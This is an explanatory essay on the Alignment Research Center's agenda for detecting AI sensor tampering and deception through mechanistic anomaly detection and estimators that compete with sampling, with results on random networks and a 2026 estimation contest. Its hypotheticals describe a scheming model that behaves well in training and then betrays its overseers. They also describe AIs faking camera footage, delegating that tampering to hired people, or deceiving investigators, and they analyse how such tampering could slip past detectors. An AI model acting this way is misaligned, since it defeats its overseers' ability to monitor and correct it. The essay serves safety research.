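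Xu thinks alarms like this are manageable if the world changes slowly and people have time to inspect each flagged case and add harmless causes to an approved list. With a million reference cases, he puts the false alarm rate at around one in a million, because a more common cause would have turned up already. That is roughly right for any single cause, but there may be many rare causes, and their combined rate could be much higher. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next case has a new cause at the share of past cases whose cause occurred exactly once. If 10,000 of the million reference cases had one-off causes, about 1% of new cases would raise a false alarm, even if the world never changed.

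### The same old motive

A broad definition of "usual" would mean fewer false alarms, but it could let a schemer through. Matolcsi points out that when a schemer betrays its overseers, it can be said to act for the same reason as always. It behaved well in training because that was the best way to gain power in the long run, and it betrays them because betrayal has become the best way to do so.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that an explanation has to be more detailed than that. It imagines a model that predicts videos but wants as many paperclips as possible. In training, the model concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it always decides to answer honestly, and its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos. After deployment, it gives some false answers to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same parts as before, but its answers now also vary with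 its strategy.

Xu made a related point when he told Filan that an AI wanting the cameras to show a diamond doesn't make them show one, so the explanation must include how the AI's chosen action produces that image. Filan answered that if an AI is good enough at getting what it wants, "it wanted this" predicts the result quite well by itself. Xu agreed that there is a compelling sense in which this argument is valid, and said he found the area confusing.

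ARC's answer is also weaker if the model wasn't perfectly honest in training. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect reference data that are both diverse enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour. A deceptive model may already have been committing small, invisible acts of subversion, so a larger act wouldn't be entirely new.

ARC designed its detector to allow for some reference cases with a bad cause, as long as their share is smaller than an allowance, ε. An explanation counts as "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the reference behaviour. The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good explanation fails to account for it.

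Suppose the diamond looks safe in the reference data because the night was quiet in 95% of cases, a wall stopped a robber in 4.9%, and undetected tampering occurred in 0.1%. If ε is 0.2%, an explanation can leave out tampering and still be plausibly good, so the detector flags tampering even though the reference data contained some. No plausibly good explanation can leave out walls, so the detector doesn't flag them. But it would if walls had accounted for only 0.15% of cases. The more tampering the reference data contains, the larger ε has to be, and the more harmless causes are rare enough to be flagged.

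This allowance handles occasional misdeeds sensibly, but operators have to know roughly how common the misdeeds are, which is hard if they can't see them. It also doesn't help with a motive that lies behind all of the model's good behaviour, because any plausibly good explanation would have to include that motive. Xu suggested establishing trust by starting from a network with random weights, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor, and checking whether later versions get their results for the same reasons. He offered this as a hope and said he didn't quite understand it.

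### When a slow model defines the right answer

ARC often works on an easier problem, called safe distillation, in which nobody has to define "unusual". Two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. One is trusted but slow, because it reasons at length before each answer. The other was trained to give the same answers much faster, but it may be a schemer. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to find these cases in about the time the fast model takes, so it can't just run the slow one.

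This might be possible, because the fast model has learned to solve the same problems. Even when it gives a wrong answer, the right one may be somewhere in its activations. But Matolcsi never saw how the slow model would help anyone find the right answer. The vague plan was to match parts of the two models that play the same role.

In chess, for example, suppose the slow model is minimax, which follows every line of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result, and the fast model is a strong chess network. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking just ten turns ahead means following about 590 trillion lines. The two models often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which parts of the minimax calculation. Without such a match, it is unclear how an explanation of their agreement would reveal that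 the network has deliberately played a bad move. He is nearly as pessimistic about realistic pairs, such as a model that answers immediately and one that writes out long chains of thought. If these models can also search the web, the explanation has to cover what they find there.

Minimax is an extreme choice, and ARC may not need to explain the agreement. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that an explanation of a chess AI should let an estimator predict how often the AI will win against a particular opponent from a particular position, with less computation than playing the games. The explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to winning, though it need not use the word "trying", so the estimate should be lower for games in which the AI isn't trying. For a takeover attempt, operators would ask how likely an investigation of the incident would be to find something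 horribly wrong.

That is more concrete than asking whether a cause is usual, and a new kind of defence wouldn't raise an alarm just for being new. But it depends on the investigation, and if the AI can also deceive the investigators, even a perfectly accurate estimate will be reassuringly low. Christiano conceded that somebody would eventually have to solve the philosophical problem of how to refer to the causes of our observations and not just to the observations.

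### Is tampering fragile?

ARC has one proposal for flagging the right cases. In Xu's summary, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be in the vault for any reason. Likewise, a new drug can cure a patient in a way no drug has before, but the patient still looks healthy to the doctor for the normal reason, that they are healthy.

In Matolcsi's account, the proposal relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half the actions of an AI that honestly guards the diamond may let the robber steal it, but every camera then shows an empty pedestal. Removing half the actions of an AI that is faking the footage may leave one camera showing a diamond while another doesn't. So the detector uses the predictor to determine what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. If the cameras disagree for any subset of those actions, the detector treats the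 plan as tampering.

ARC's version removes parts of the explanation. Xu described to Filan a vault with a camera, a scale and five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register a diamond. A search for the cheapest plan that turns both sensors on will therefore find tampering, which costs two dollars instead of three.

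In the reference data, each sensor is on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on a quarter of the time, but they are on together half the time because a real diamond sets off both. The detector looks for an explanation that meets two conditions:

- It accounts for about 99.9% of what the sensors do in the reference data.
- It accounts for each sensor being on in the new case, taken separately.

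Among the explanations that meet both, the detector picks the one that does least to account for the two sensors being on *together*.

If the AI builds the wall, the explanation has to include the wall, because without it neither sensor would be on. It also has to include the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors, or it wouldn't fit the reference data. Together these facts imply that both sensors are on, so the detector raises no alarm, even though the AI has never built a wall before. If the AI pulls the last two levers, each sensor is on because of a separate fault. Two faults almost never coincided in the reference data, so the explanation can leave out what happens when they do. It then doesn't account for both sensors being on together, so the detector raises an alarm.

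Anyone told that the camera is on and the scale is on would conclude that both are on. The method works only if an explanation can include the two separate facts without including that conclusion. This is less strange for the estimators of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which track averages and covariances and use only the connections given in the explanation. It is unknown whether other kinds of explanation can work this way, and in 2022 ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

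Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever, but his first complaint is that it has little to do with the rest of ARC's agenda. If a plan is in English, you can delete half its sentences and run the predictor again without any theory of explanation. If nobody can read the plan, you can still delete pieces of it, or add noise to the AI's activations and see whether the AI gives itself away. He considers such experiments very promising. He never saw a concrete proposal for doing better with formal explanations, though he says he may have misunderstood ARC's version. The lever example suggests what such a proposal might look like, but only for two sensors whose connections are already known.

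The number of selections to check also grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, since he thinks an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.

Delegation is harder to deal with. Suppose the AI hires people to fake the footage. If it carries out only half of the hiring plan, the crew probably either does the whole job or doesn't turn up, and the cameras agree either way. Removing parts of the explanation might help, since the crew faking the first camera's footage would be one part and faking the second's would be another. But this explanation relies on the crew's goals, which brings back the problem of how far explanations may rely on goals. Matolcsi also doesn't know what removing a part means. For example, an honest AI's success depends on gravity staying constant, and he has no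 idea whether the predicted cameras would still agree if one removed that fact from the explanation.

Finally, the robber may tamper with the cameras too. An honest AI then has to protect the diamond and every camera. If you remove half of its actions, the robber fakes the footage from the undefended cameras, the cameras disagree, and the detector flags the honest AI. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Matolcsi ranks it below his other concerns, but it seems serious, because a capable thief would fake the footage.

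### What if nothing can tell the causes apart?

The broadest defence from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is that some of these difficulties would stop everyone else too. ARC's "tractability of discrimination" claim is that, for a model that predicts the results of actions, we can efficiently find a program that separates good actions from those that tamper with the sensors. If this is false, even perfect labels wouldn't be enough to train a probe that recognises tampering.

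ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores how it could be false, using the test that primes always pass and a few other numbers, such as 561, pass by coincidence. A search for a number above 5 that ends in 5 and passes the test for every starting value (not just 2) can't find a prime, because all such numbers are divisible by 5. But it can still find 1105, which is 5 × 13 × 17. A number without repeated prime factors passes if each prime factor minus 1 divides the number minus 1, and 4, 12 and 16 all happen to divide 1104. Similarly, an AI searching for plans that look good could find one that involves tampering if no better test existed.

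Better tests for primes do exist, and Christiano knew of no case where two clearly different causes couldn't be told apart efficiently. Another of his examples is the determinant of a grid of numbers, which for a two-by-two grid is *ad* − *bc*. It can be zero because the top row (*a* and *b*) is all zeros, or because the terms happen to cancel, as in 2 × 3 − 1 × 6. Replacing every non-zero entry with a new random number shows which cause is at work, because the determinant stays zero in the first case and almost certainly becomes non-zero in the second.

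One reader later offered a possible counterexample. In arithmetic where only odd and even matter, *x*² + *x* always counts as zero because it is always even, although its coefficients aren't zero. A fast test can tell whether a complicated formula has non-zero coefficients, but no known fast test can tell whether such a formula is ever odd or, like *x*² + *x*, always even. One could argue that a positive result on the first test has only one cause, since the test responds to the coefficients in both cases. The reader didn't find the example fully satisfying, and it is hard to settle without a definition of "clearly different".

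In late 2022 Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He was doubtful partly because a computer might not be able to derive a good test from the bad one, even where a good test exists. For primes, mathematicians took more than three centuries to get from the bad test to a good one.

The argument does establish that a failure here would be a problem for approaches other than ARC's. According to ARC, interpretability would face the same problem, because understanding a model doesn't help if no efficient procedure can recognise tampering. That is a reason to worry about the alternatives, but not a reason to expect ARC's detector to work. If discrimination is possible, a probe trained on good labels might be enough. Matolcsi's main objection also stands even if the claim is true, because a perfect ability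 to tell causes apart would still separate the nanobot defence from a quiet night without indicating which differences matter.

If it is false, ARC would look for another property of tampering to exploit. It could make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the job. Or it could make them robust enough that nobody could tamper by accident, then look for signs that the AI is trying to tamper. Christiano thinks the first approach could work for a long time, but he finds it really scary to imagine a world where the most capable AI systems all want to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them.

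## What has the theory achieved on actual networks?

ARC can now beat random sampling by a wide margin on networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. It has achieved much less on trained networks, although its experiments began with them.

### Rare words from small language models

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested low probability estimation on trained transformers with one to four layers. They chose words that a model would almost never rank first as the next word, and tried to estimate how often it would do so on random inputs of a given kind. The rare word stood in for a rare catastrophe, which Hilton argued could become much more common once the model's inputs change.

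They compared ordinary sampling with two families of methods:

- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare word, then draws inputs like these more often than chance would. To correct for this, it gives each one less weight. An input drawn 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a case.
- *Activation extrapolation* runs ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores from which the model picks its next word, and calculates how often that distribution would make the rare word win.

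Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for ARC, because activation extrapolation is closer to its own approach. Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the rare output, so it would not help with Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves only on inputs with a particular hash.

### Random half-spaces

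In 2025, ARC turned to simpler objects that it could analyse completely. Suppose we pick *k* random arrows in *n*-dimensional space and want to know what share of all directions lies within 90° of every arrow. For two arrows at right angles, the share is a quarter. If they are only 80° apart, it rises to about 28%. With many arrows there is no simple formula, and the effects of small departures from right angles add up.

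This is a miniature network with random weights. Each arrow acts as a unit that outputs 1 if the input is on its side and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs 1 only if every unit does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates its average output by taking one arrow at a time:

1. Start with a function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by the first arrow's 0-or-1 function. Replace the result with the polynomial of limited degree that fits it best.
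3. Repeat this for each of the other arrows.
4. Calculate the exact average of the final polynomial, which is easy.

The time the estimator is allowed determines the degree of the polynomials it uses. In 100 dimensions, an estimator competing with a million samples uses polynomials of degree 3, because 100³ is a million. The hard part was fitting them fast enough. ARC found that the method is competitive with sampling both in theory and in practice.

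The same approach works for some other random problems, such as estimating what share of true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logic formula, or estimating the permanent of a random grid of +1s and −1s. The permanent is like the determinant, but with every subtraction replaced by addition. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) presented these as cases of a fairly general method for averages of random products. But ARC had no solution for arrows chosen by a learning algorithm, and it wasn't sure whether the estimator would need an explanation in that case.

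For a while, ARC hoped to show that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that do this for random logic formulas, for certain calculations with large random arrays, and for the covariances produced by a chain of linear operations. The covariance estimator works even if an adversary picks the operations.

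However, the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators do as well as sampling, but ARC's researchers had evidently expected too much of these estimators in general.

### A network with one trained layer

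ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights, also in 2025, was purely theoretical. It considered a network with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The weights into the hidden layer are random, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden units into the output.

Cumulant propagation, which passes averages, covariances and higher-order cumulants from layer to layer, fails even in this case. With random weights, the low-order cumulants are the largest, so an estimator can safely drop the rest. But training could produce second-layer weights for which the high-order cumulants matter most.

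The Alignment Research Center therefore approximates the network, up to its last non-linear step, by a polynomial in the inputs. It stores the coefficients in tables, one for each degree. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series of products of these tables. This leaves two problems:

- *Getting the tables.* The estimator receives them as advice. If the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples the estimator is competing with, the advice has enough room for all the tables it needs. ARC believes that a program could build them up while training runs.
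- *Adding up the series.* Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. Otherwise the estimator has to recognise which terms are negligible and skip them. ARC had made substantial progress on this but hadn't finished.

This is a small example of ARC's plan to record structure during training. ARC acknowledges that the case is very narrow. ARC wasn't sure that a finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice, because it would probably be quite complicated.

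### Wide random networks

ARC's most complete result is the 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues on simple layered networks with random weights. Their estimator takes the weights of one particular network and estimates each output's average over normally distributed inputs. Much of the existing theory of wide networks instead averages over all possible random weights. That would make this task trivial, because positive and negative weights are equally likely, so every output would average zero.

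The estimator uses cumulant propagation instead of running the network. Wu and colleagues proved that it can be faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width. To see where the factor comes from, let each layer have *n* units and ignore constant factors and depth. One run of the network takes about *n*² multiplications per layer, one for each weight. After *N* runs, sampling has a squared error of about 1/*N*.

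| What the estimator tracks | Cost, in runs of the network | Its squared error | Sampling's squared error at that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages and covariances | *n* | 1/*n*² | 1/*n* |
| Third-order cumulants too | *n*² | 1/*n*³ | 1/*n*² |
| The same, stored compactly | *n* | 1/*n*³ | 1/*n* |

The last row depends on a compact form of the table of third-order cumulants. The table has *n*³ entries, but Wu and colleagues found a way to write it with about *n*² numbers and keep it in that form through every layer. The same method saves a factor of *n* at every higher order.

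Without compact storage, the method could only be guaranteed to match sampling. For a squared error just below 1/*n*², covariances aren't quite accurate enough, so the estimator needs third-order cumulants. In their ordinary form, these take as much compute as *n*² runs, which is also what sampling would need. With compact storage, the estimator needs the equivalent of only *n* runs, a factor of *n* less than sampling. For some error targets, the reduction is larger.

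The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a squared error of at most about 1/*n*². It also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend it.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the method on random ReLU multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of layered network, with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. It uses about 17 billion sampled runs to estimate the true averages. In the main test, with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes needed fewer than a hundredth as many operations to reach the same error. With 2 hidden layers, the error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same amount of compute.

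Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws would, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, which was not enough to explain the gain.

ARC published the basic algorithm in 2022, but the details that made it accurate are new, such as the separate treatment of groups that include the same unit more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed these details, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the method no longer competed with sampling. ARC says it found them only because it had made beating sampling its goal. This is evidence that a precise target helps research, although the target here was a benchmark that anyone can run rather than a definition of explanation.

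### Rare events and a new way to train

For ARC's purposes, the estimates of rare events matter more than the averages. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. They tested 205 random networks of width 256 and gave the estimator about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs use.

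With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The estimator's typical error was still under 30% for events at around 1 in 570,000, and it beat sampling and three other methods down to around 1 in 50 million. This is the best evidence so far that reading the weights can reveal something that testing would miss. But the rare event was a large value in a random network, so there was no hidden trigger to find.

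The estimates also change smoothly as the weights change, so developers could use them in training. Mechanistic training would reduce the estimated loss instead of the loss measured on samples. With an accurate estimate of a dangerous event's probability, training could then make the event less likely even if it never appeared in a sample.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained a "student" network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random "teacher" network with 16, a process they call mechanistic distillation. Both networks had 4 hidden layers. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar compute per step.

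Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks. The student's weights start out random, but training makes them less so. The networks were also very narrow, and the method does worst on narrow networks. The experiment shows that mechanistic training can run and make progress, but the test didn't include rare failures, so it doesn't show that mechanistic training avoids them.

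### Speed, depth and width

The comparisons so far count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. Most of the operations are matrix multiplications, which computers do very fast, but most of the running time is spent on the small share of other operations. ARC did not seriously try to speed this up and expects that someone could.

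Depth is a more fundamental limit. Each layer adds error, and the next layer passes it on. With *L* hidden layers and cumulants up to order *K*, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*) to the power *K*. If *K* is 3, doubling the depth multiplies this bound by eight, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. In their tests at width 256, the method began to do worse than sampling at 8 hidden layers when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could even make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues believe a better algorithm could avoid the penalty for depth, but they haven't found one.

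The results also cover only one kind of network. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, is probably much harder to analyze, because reusing weights can create structure even when the weights are random. ARC thinks solving random recurrent networks might be a major step towards the general principle. It also listed random transformers as a problem for later work.

### A contest at 32 layers

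ARC ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, its 2026 contest on random networks, with the contest platform AIcrowd. Each entry received a network's weights and a fixed budget of operations, and had to estimate each last-layer unit's average value. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a minimum share if the entry used less. Lower scores were better. AIcrowd's page included a prediction that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely, but the rules allowed any method.

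The example on that page had 8 layers. The first phase, which carried $50,000 in prizes, used networks with 32 layers and kept the width at 256, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. The compute budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each network.

Participants who stayed with cumulants struggled. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes an entry that corrected the method with calibrated constants, and *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes another mechanistic attempt that also relied on some fitting. Both beat ARC's bundled example, which tracks only averages and covariances, but neither came close to the best published entries.

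The best published entries improved on sampling instead. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* tests two old tricks. The first pairs each random input with its mirror image, so some errors cancel. The second adjusts the whole batch to match known properties of the bell curve. In the entrant's own tests with 5,000 samples, the first trick cut the squared error by a quarter, and both together cut it by nearly two thirds. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the same team, Team Puffi, describes a second entry that did better still. This entry ran the network on a structured set of inputs and combined the results with an analytical estimate for the early layers.

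| Phase 1 entry | Main approach | Score (× 10⁻⁸, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC's bundled example | Averages and covariances | 662 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Cumulants with some fitting | 165 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | Cumulants with calibration | 99.7 |
| *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* | Improved sampling | 28.8 |
| Team Puffi, other entry | Structured inputs plus an analytical estimate | 9.1 |

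The published entries are a biased sample. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which the participant jamesrahenry compiled in August, mentions one entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions. Of these, 864 scored better than the entrant's own, and almost none came with an explanation. The prizes for the best scores gave the leaders a reason not to explain their methods. But AIcrowd, which could see all the submissions, also reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

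This is unsurprising given Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth. The depth was 1/64 of the width in their main test and 1/8 in Phase 1. With third-order cumulants, that eightfold increase raises the conjectured limit on the squared error by a factor of 512. The contest confirmed a weakness that ARC had already described, and dozens of attempts to fix it produced no published mechanistic method that could compete.

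### A contest at 16 layers

For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 units per layer and 16 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* states that this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The new depth was 1/64 of the width, as in Wu and colleagues' main test. This choice is reasonable in a contest meant to develop such methods, but it means success in Phase 2 can't show that they win on networks of every shape.

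On these networks the ranking reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team that stood around tenth on the public leaderboard in September, reports a score of 0.54 × 10⁻⁸ with a cumulant method. Plain sampling scored about 120 × 10⁻⁸, more than 200 times worse. The improved sampling methods from Phase 1 would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because Team Puffi's better entry had beaten plain sampling by a factor of only about seven, judging by the published figures.

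504aldo started from Wu and colleagues' algorithm, which in its published form would have cost 3.7 times the whole budget. Most of the work went into making it cheaper:

- Some of the sums could be rearranged, which gave exactly the same answer with far fewer matrix multiplications.
- Each layer adds its own departure from the bell curve, and the estimator has to carry all of these forward to the end. 504aldo found that leaving out even one made the error about four times larger. But the older ones can be squeezed into a much smaller table with little loss.
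- A known shortcut for multiplying large matrices cut the cost further. The organisers confirmed that it was within the rules.

Adding third-order cumulants reduced the squared error to about 1/88 of the error with covariances alone. A correction for fourth-order cumulants, which takes little compute, then halved the remaining error. The correction assumes that part of the fourth-order table is proportional to the covariances, with a single multiplier for each layer. 504aldo measured these multipliers on eight public networks but doesn't know why the rule works.

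It is debatable whether this is still mechanistic, because the multipliers come from observing other random networks and the estimator assumes that a new network will resemble them. But most of the improvement came from the third-order cumulants, for which the estimator uses the formulas in Wu and colleagues' paper.

504aldo's figures are public leaderboard scores from September. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the organisers award the score prizes only after rerunning each team's chosen entry on new networks. In September the leading entry had an error about 20% lower than 504aldo's and used about 16% of the budget, against 504aldo's 25%. 504aldo couldn't work out how the leader did this, and guessed that the method represented the cumulants in an entirely different way. The final winners' methods may therefore change this assessment, including how much credit ARC's algorithm deserves.

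The contest also shows an advantage of ARC's newer, more precise goals. A contest like this needs a clear score, which a goal like "explain why the network does that" doesn't provide. When a problem has a clear score, people outside ARC can use AI to make progress on it without first absorbing ARC's philosophy. For example, 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, while Anthropic's Claude wrote every line of the estimator.

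Phase 2 also suggests that depth alone may not prevent the method from working on large models. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth is only 1/128 of its width. But Wu and colleagues' error formula does not apply to transformer layers or to trained weights, and GPT-3 has both.

### What trained networks would require

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which you prove the first case and then show that each case leads to the next. Every network starts with random weights, so the 2026 paper handles part of the first case. The next step is to update the estimator's explanation each time training adjusts the weights, so that its estimates stay accurate through the end of training. ARC expects this to be much harder.

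Training could make some high-order cumulants matter a great deal, as with the trained second layer. The advice would have to specify which ones to track as the weights change.

The advice could describe a more structured kind of randomness. Suppose training has turned half the units in a layer into near-copies of the other half. Those weights would be very surprising if each were independent, but not if the units came in pairs with small random differences. If the advice described this pairing, the estimator could take it into account and treat the differences as random. Wu and colleagues describe this as splitting the weights into a part that training has selected and a part that is still random.

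ARC doesn't think the idea works as it stands. A network might first pass its own weights through a one-way function, such as a hash function. Its behaviour would then depend on structure in the function's output that a compact description of the original weights might not reveal. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but ARC wants a method that would work even in that case.

Real inputs are another obstacle, because all the successful estimates above use bell curves or other distributions that somebody can write down, whereas a language model's inputs are real-world text. Wu and colleagues call this a key challenge, but also cite an encouraging result from outside ARC. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by calculating averages and covariances separately for each digit and passing them through the network.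 So propagating statistics can be useful on trained networks with real data, at least for an easy task where low-order statistics contain most of the relevant information. The result doesn't show that the method would catch a rare failure that depends on high-order statistics.

If all of this worked, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would watch a powerful model's training for new structure, turn that structure into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce the estimate. Training would then favour any change that lowers the estimate, including one that leaves the danger in place but hides it from the estimator. The advice would have to keep up as training pushes the network towards dangers the estimator misses. None of the results on random networks tests this, and for trained networks, ARC still can't deduce the accuracy of its own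 432-weight example.

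## Has progress been too slow, and how could an outsider tell?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected to be further along by now. When Christiano set out its three-step plan in a late 2022 post, he called every step very difficult, but he expected significant progress within six months on formalising explanation and on checking new cases against it. Although he saw the search for explanations as the main risk, he expected it to take closer to 30% of ARC's research than 70%, because he thought it much easier to ask whether a computer can find explanations once somebody has defined them.

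### What became of the forecast

ARC has made some progress on the definition. Its 2024 paper on heuristic estimators added to the requirements for a general estimator, but nobody has found an estimator that meets them all. By the time Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC had postponed work on the general formal language for heuristic arguments to concentrate on what neural networks need, though it still hoped to build the language eventually. Matolcsi thinks that would be a revolutionary achievement, because mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments and nobody has created anything like the formal languages that exist for proofs. If he is right, six months was never a realistic timeline.

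ARC has made less progress on the checking. In July 2023, when Filan introduced his interview with Xu, ARC still hoped to get a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly from heuristic arguments. ARC sketched a method for the check in 2024, but it needs the general estimator that nobody has. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer reported that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He said he couldn't begin to explain how it would work, and he didn't get the sense that any of his colleagues could either.

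Winer was speaking for himself and added that many of his colleagues remain optimistic. But Christiano's description is similar. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC hadn't recently spent much time on how to use explanations to identify the causes of what we observe, and referred readers to an old post for the basic intuition.

Christiano never defined "significant progress", so a generous reader could count the 2024 paper. His guess about where the difficulty lay is harder to defend, because the parts he was hopeful about have turned out to be hard, as has finding explanations.

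### The plan in 2026

Winer lists five ingredients that ARC needs, which are at very different stages:

- *Mechanistic estimators.* ARC has good ones for wide random networks and for several other random problems.
- *Tools that notice structure during training and turn it into advice.* ARC has only a best guess about what form the advice should take.
- *A way to handle real-world inputs.* ARC has technical questions to work on here but has barely started.
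- *Something to align to.* ARC needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function can be slow and impractical. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and thinks ARC won't be able to test its ideas about it for years.
- *Anomaly detection.* Winer marks this as optional and says it is mostly on the back burner.

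The questions about real-world inputs show what ARC now means by a tractable problem. Suppose a network's input is a single number from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown average. Winer would use samples only to estimate that average, then deduce the network's behaviour from the resulting curve. If the true average is 0, this method estimates how often the input exceeds 3 with a squared error about 70 times smaller than counting such cases in the same samples. However, it relies on knowing the shape of the curve in advance, and nobody knows the equivalent for the messages people send to a chatbot.

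### Why the pace was hard to judge

For its first few years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published little that would have let an outsider follow its progress. When ARC introduced anomaly detection in a 2022 post, it warned that the post was "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes how a visitor who had known of ARC since its founding in 2021, and had always wondered what its researchers were doing, found out by spending two weeks there in late 2025.

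People inside ARC had trouble too. Soon after joining in October 2023, Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations of the agenda, and ARC supported him. He started drafting but repeatedly failed to present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it most fully. He kept postponing the project until he understood their views better, but he never reached that point. He published only after leaving ARC, and cautioned that for some of his objections, ARC might have answers he had failed to understand. He takes much of the blame for how little ARC had told the public.

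It is a bad sign when a full-time researcher can't restate the plan to its architects' satisfaction after more than a year. An outsider couldn't tell whether the architects had a good idea that was hard to put into words or an idea that was vaguer than they realised. The plan is also fragile, because much of it depends on what a few people have in their heads. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, but not Xu.

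In 2024 ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* to explain how its separate projects fitted together. One outside reader liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious, more collaborative version that would improve and test the assumptions researchers make when they analyse a model statistically. The reader didn't want ARC to treat its approach as the foundation for a universal theory of interpretability. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, which suggests that few outsiders had understood the work well enough to criticise it usefully.

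Better writing wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because until 2025 ARC had no agreed measure of a good explanation. In a technical note from January 2024, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu analysed a small network trained to pick the largest of several numbers. He wanted to estimate the average probability it puts on the correct answer over random inputs. But he found it confusing to say which part of his calculation was the estimator and which was the explanation, so he treated them as one object. A calculation like that can be accurate for one network without bringing a general estimator any closer, and without an agreed measure, readers couldn't decide how much credit it deserved.

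### A target that others can check

This changed in 2025, when ARC made competing with random sampling its goal. Neyman wrote in *ARC progress update* (titled *Competing with sampling* on ARC's site) that conceptual and theoretical progress that year had been the fastest since he first interned there in 2022. He gave most of the credit to the new goal.

Neyman was judging his own team, and the earlier pace had set a low bar. But his post also described three pieces of unpublished work, so we can check what became of them:

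- ARC had a method for random half-spaces and some related problems, and intended to publish it within months. It did so in 2026.
- For random layered networks, it had a promising experiment and a sketch of a proof. The paper with the proof also came out in 2026.
- For networks with one trained layer, it had a partial solution. The recent posts that ARC lists on its site don't include a complete one.

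This is a much better record than the 2022 forecast's. Of the three pieces, only the unfinished one involves training.

According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of the field, between one and ten people work on this full time. It lists four outputs, including Matolcsi's account of the obstacles. So few people could easily need more than four years to found a new area of mathematics, so slow progress alone is weak evidence that the idea is wrong, though it is stronger evidence that the detector may not arrive in time to be useful.

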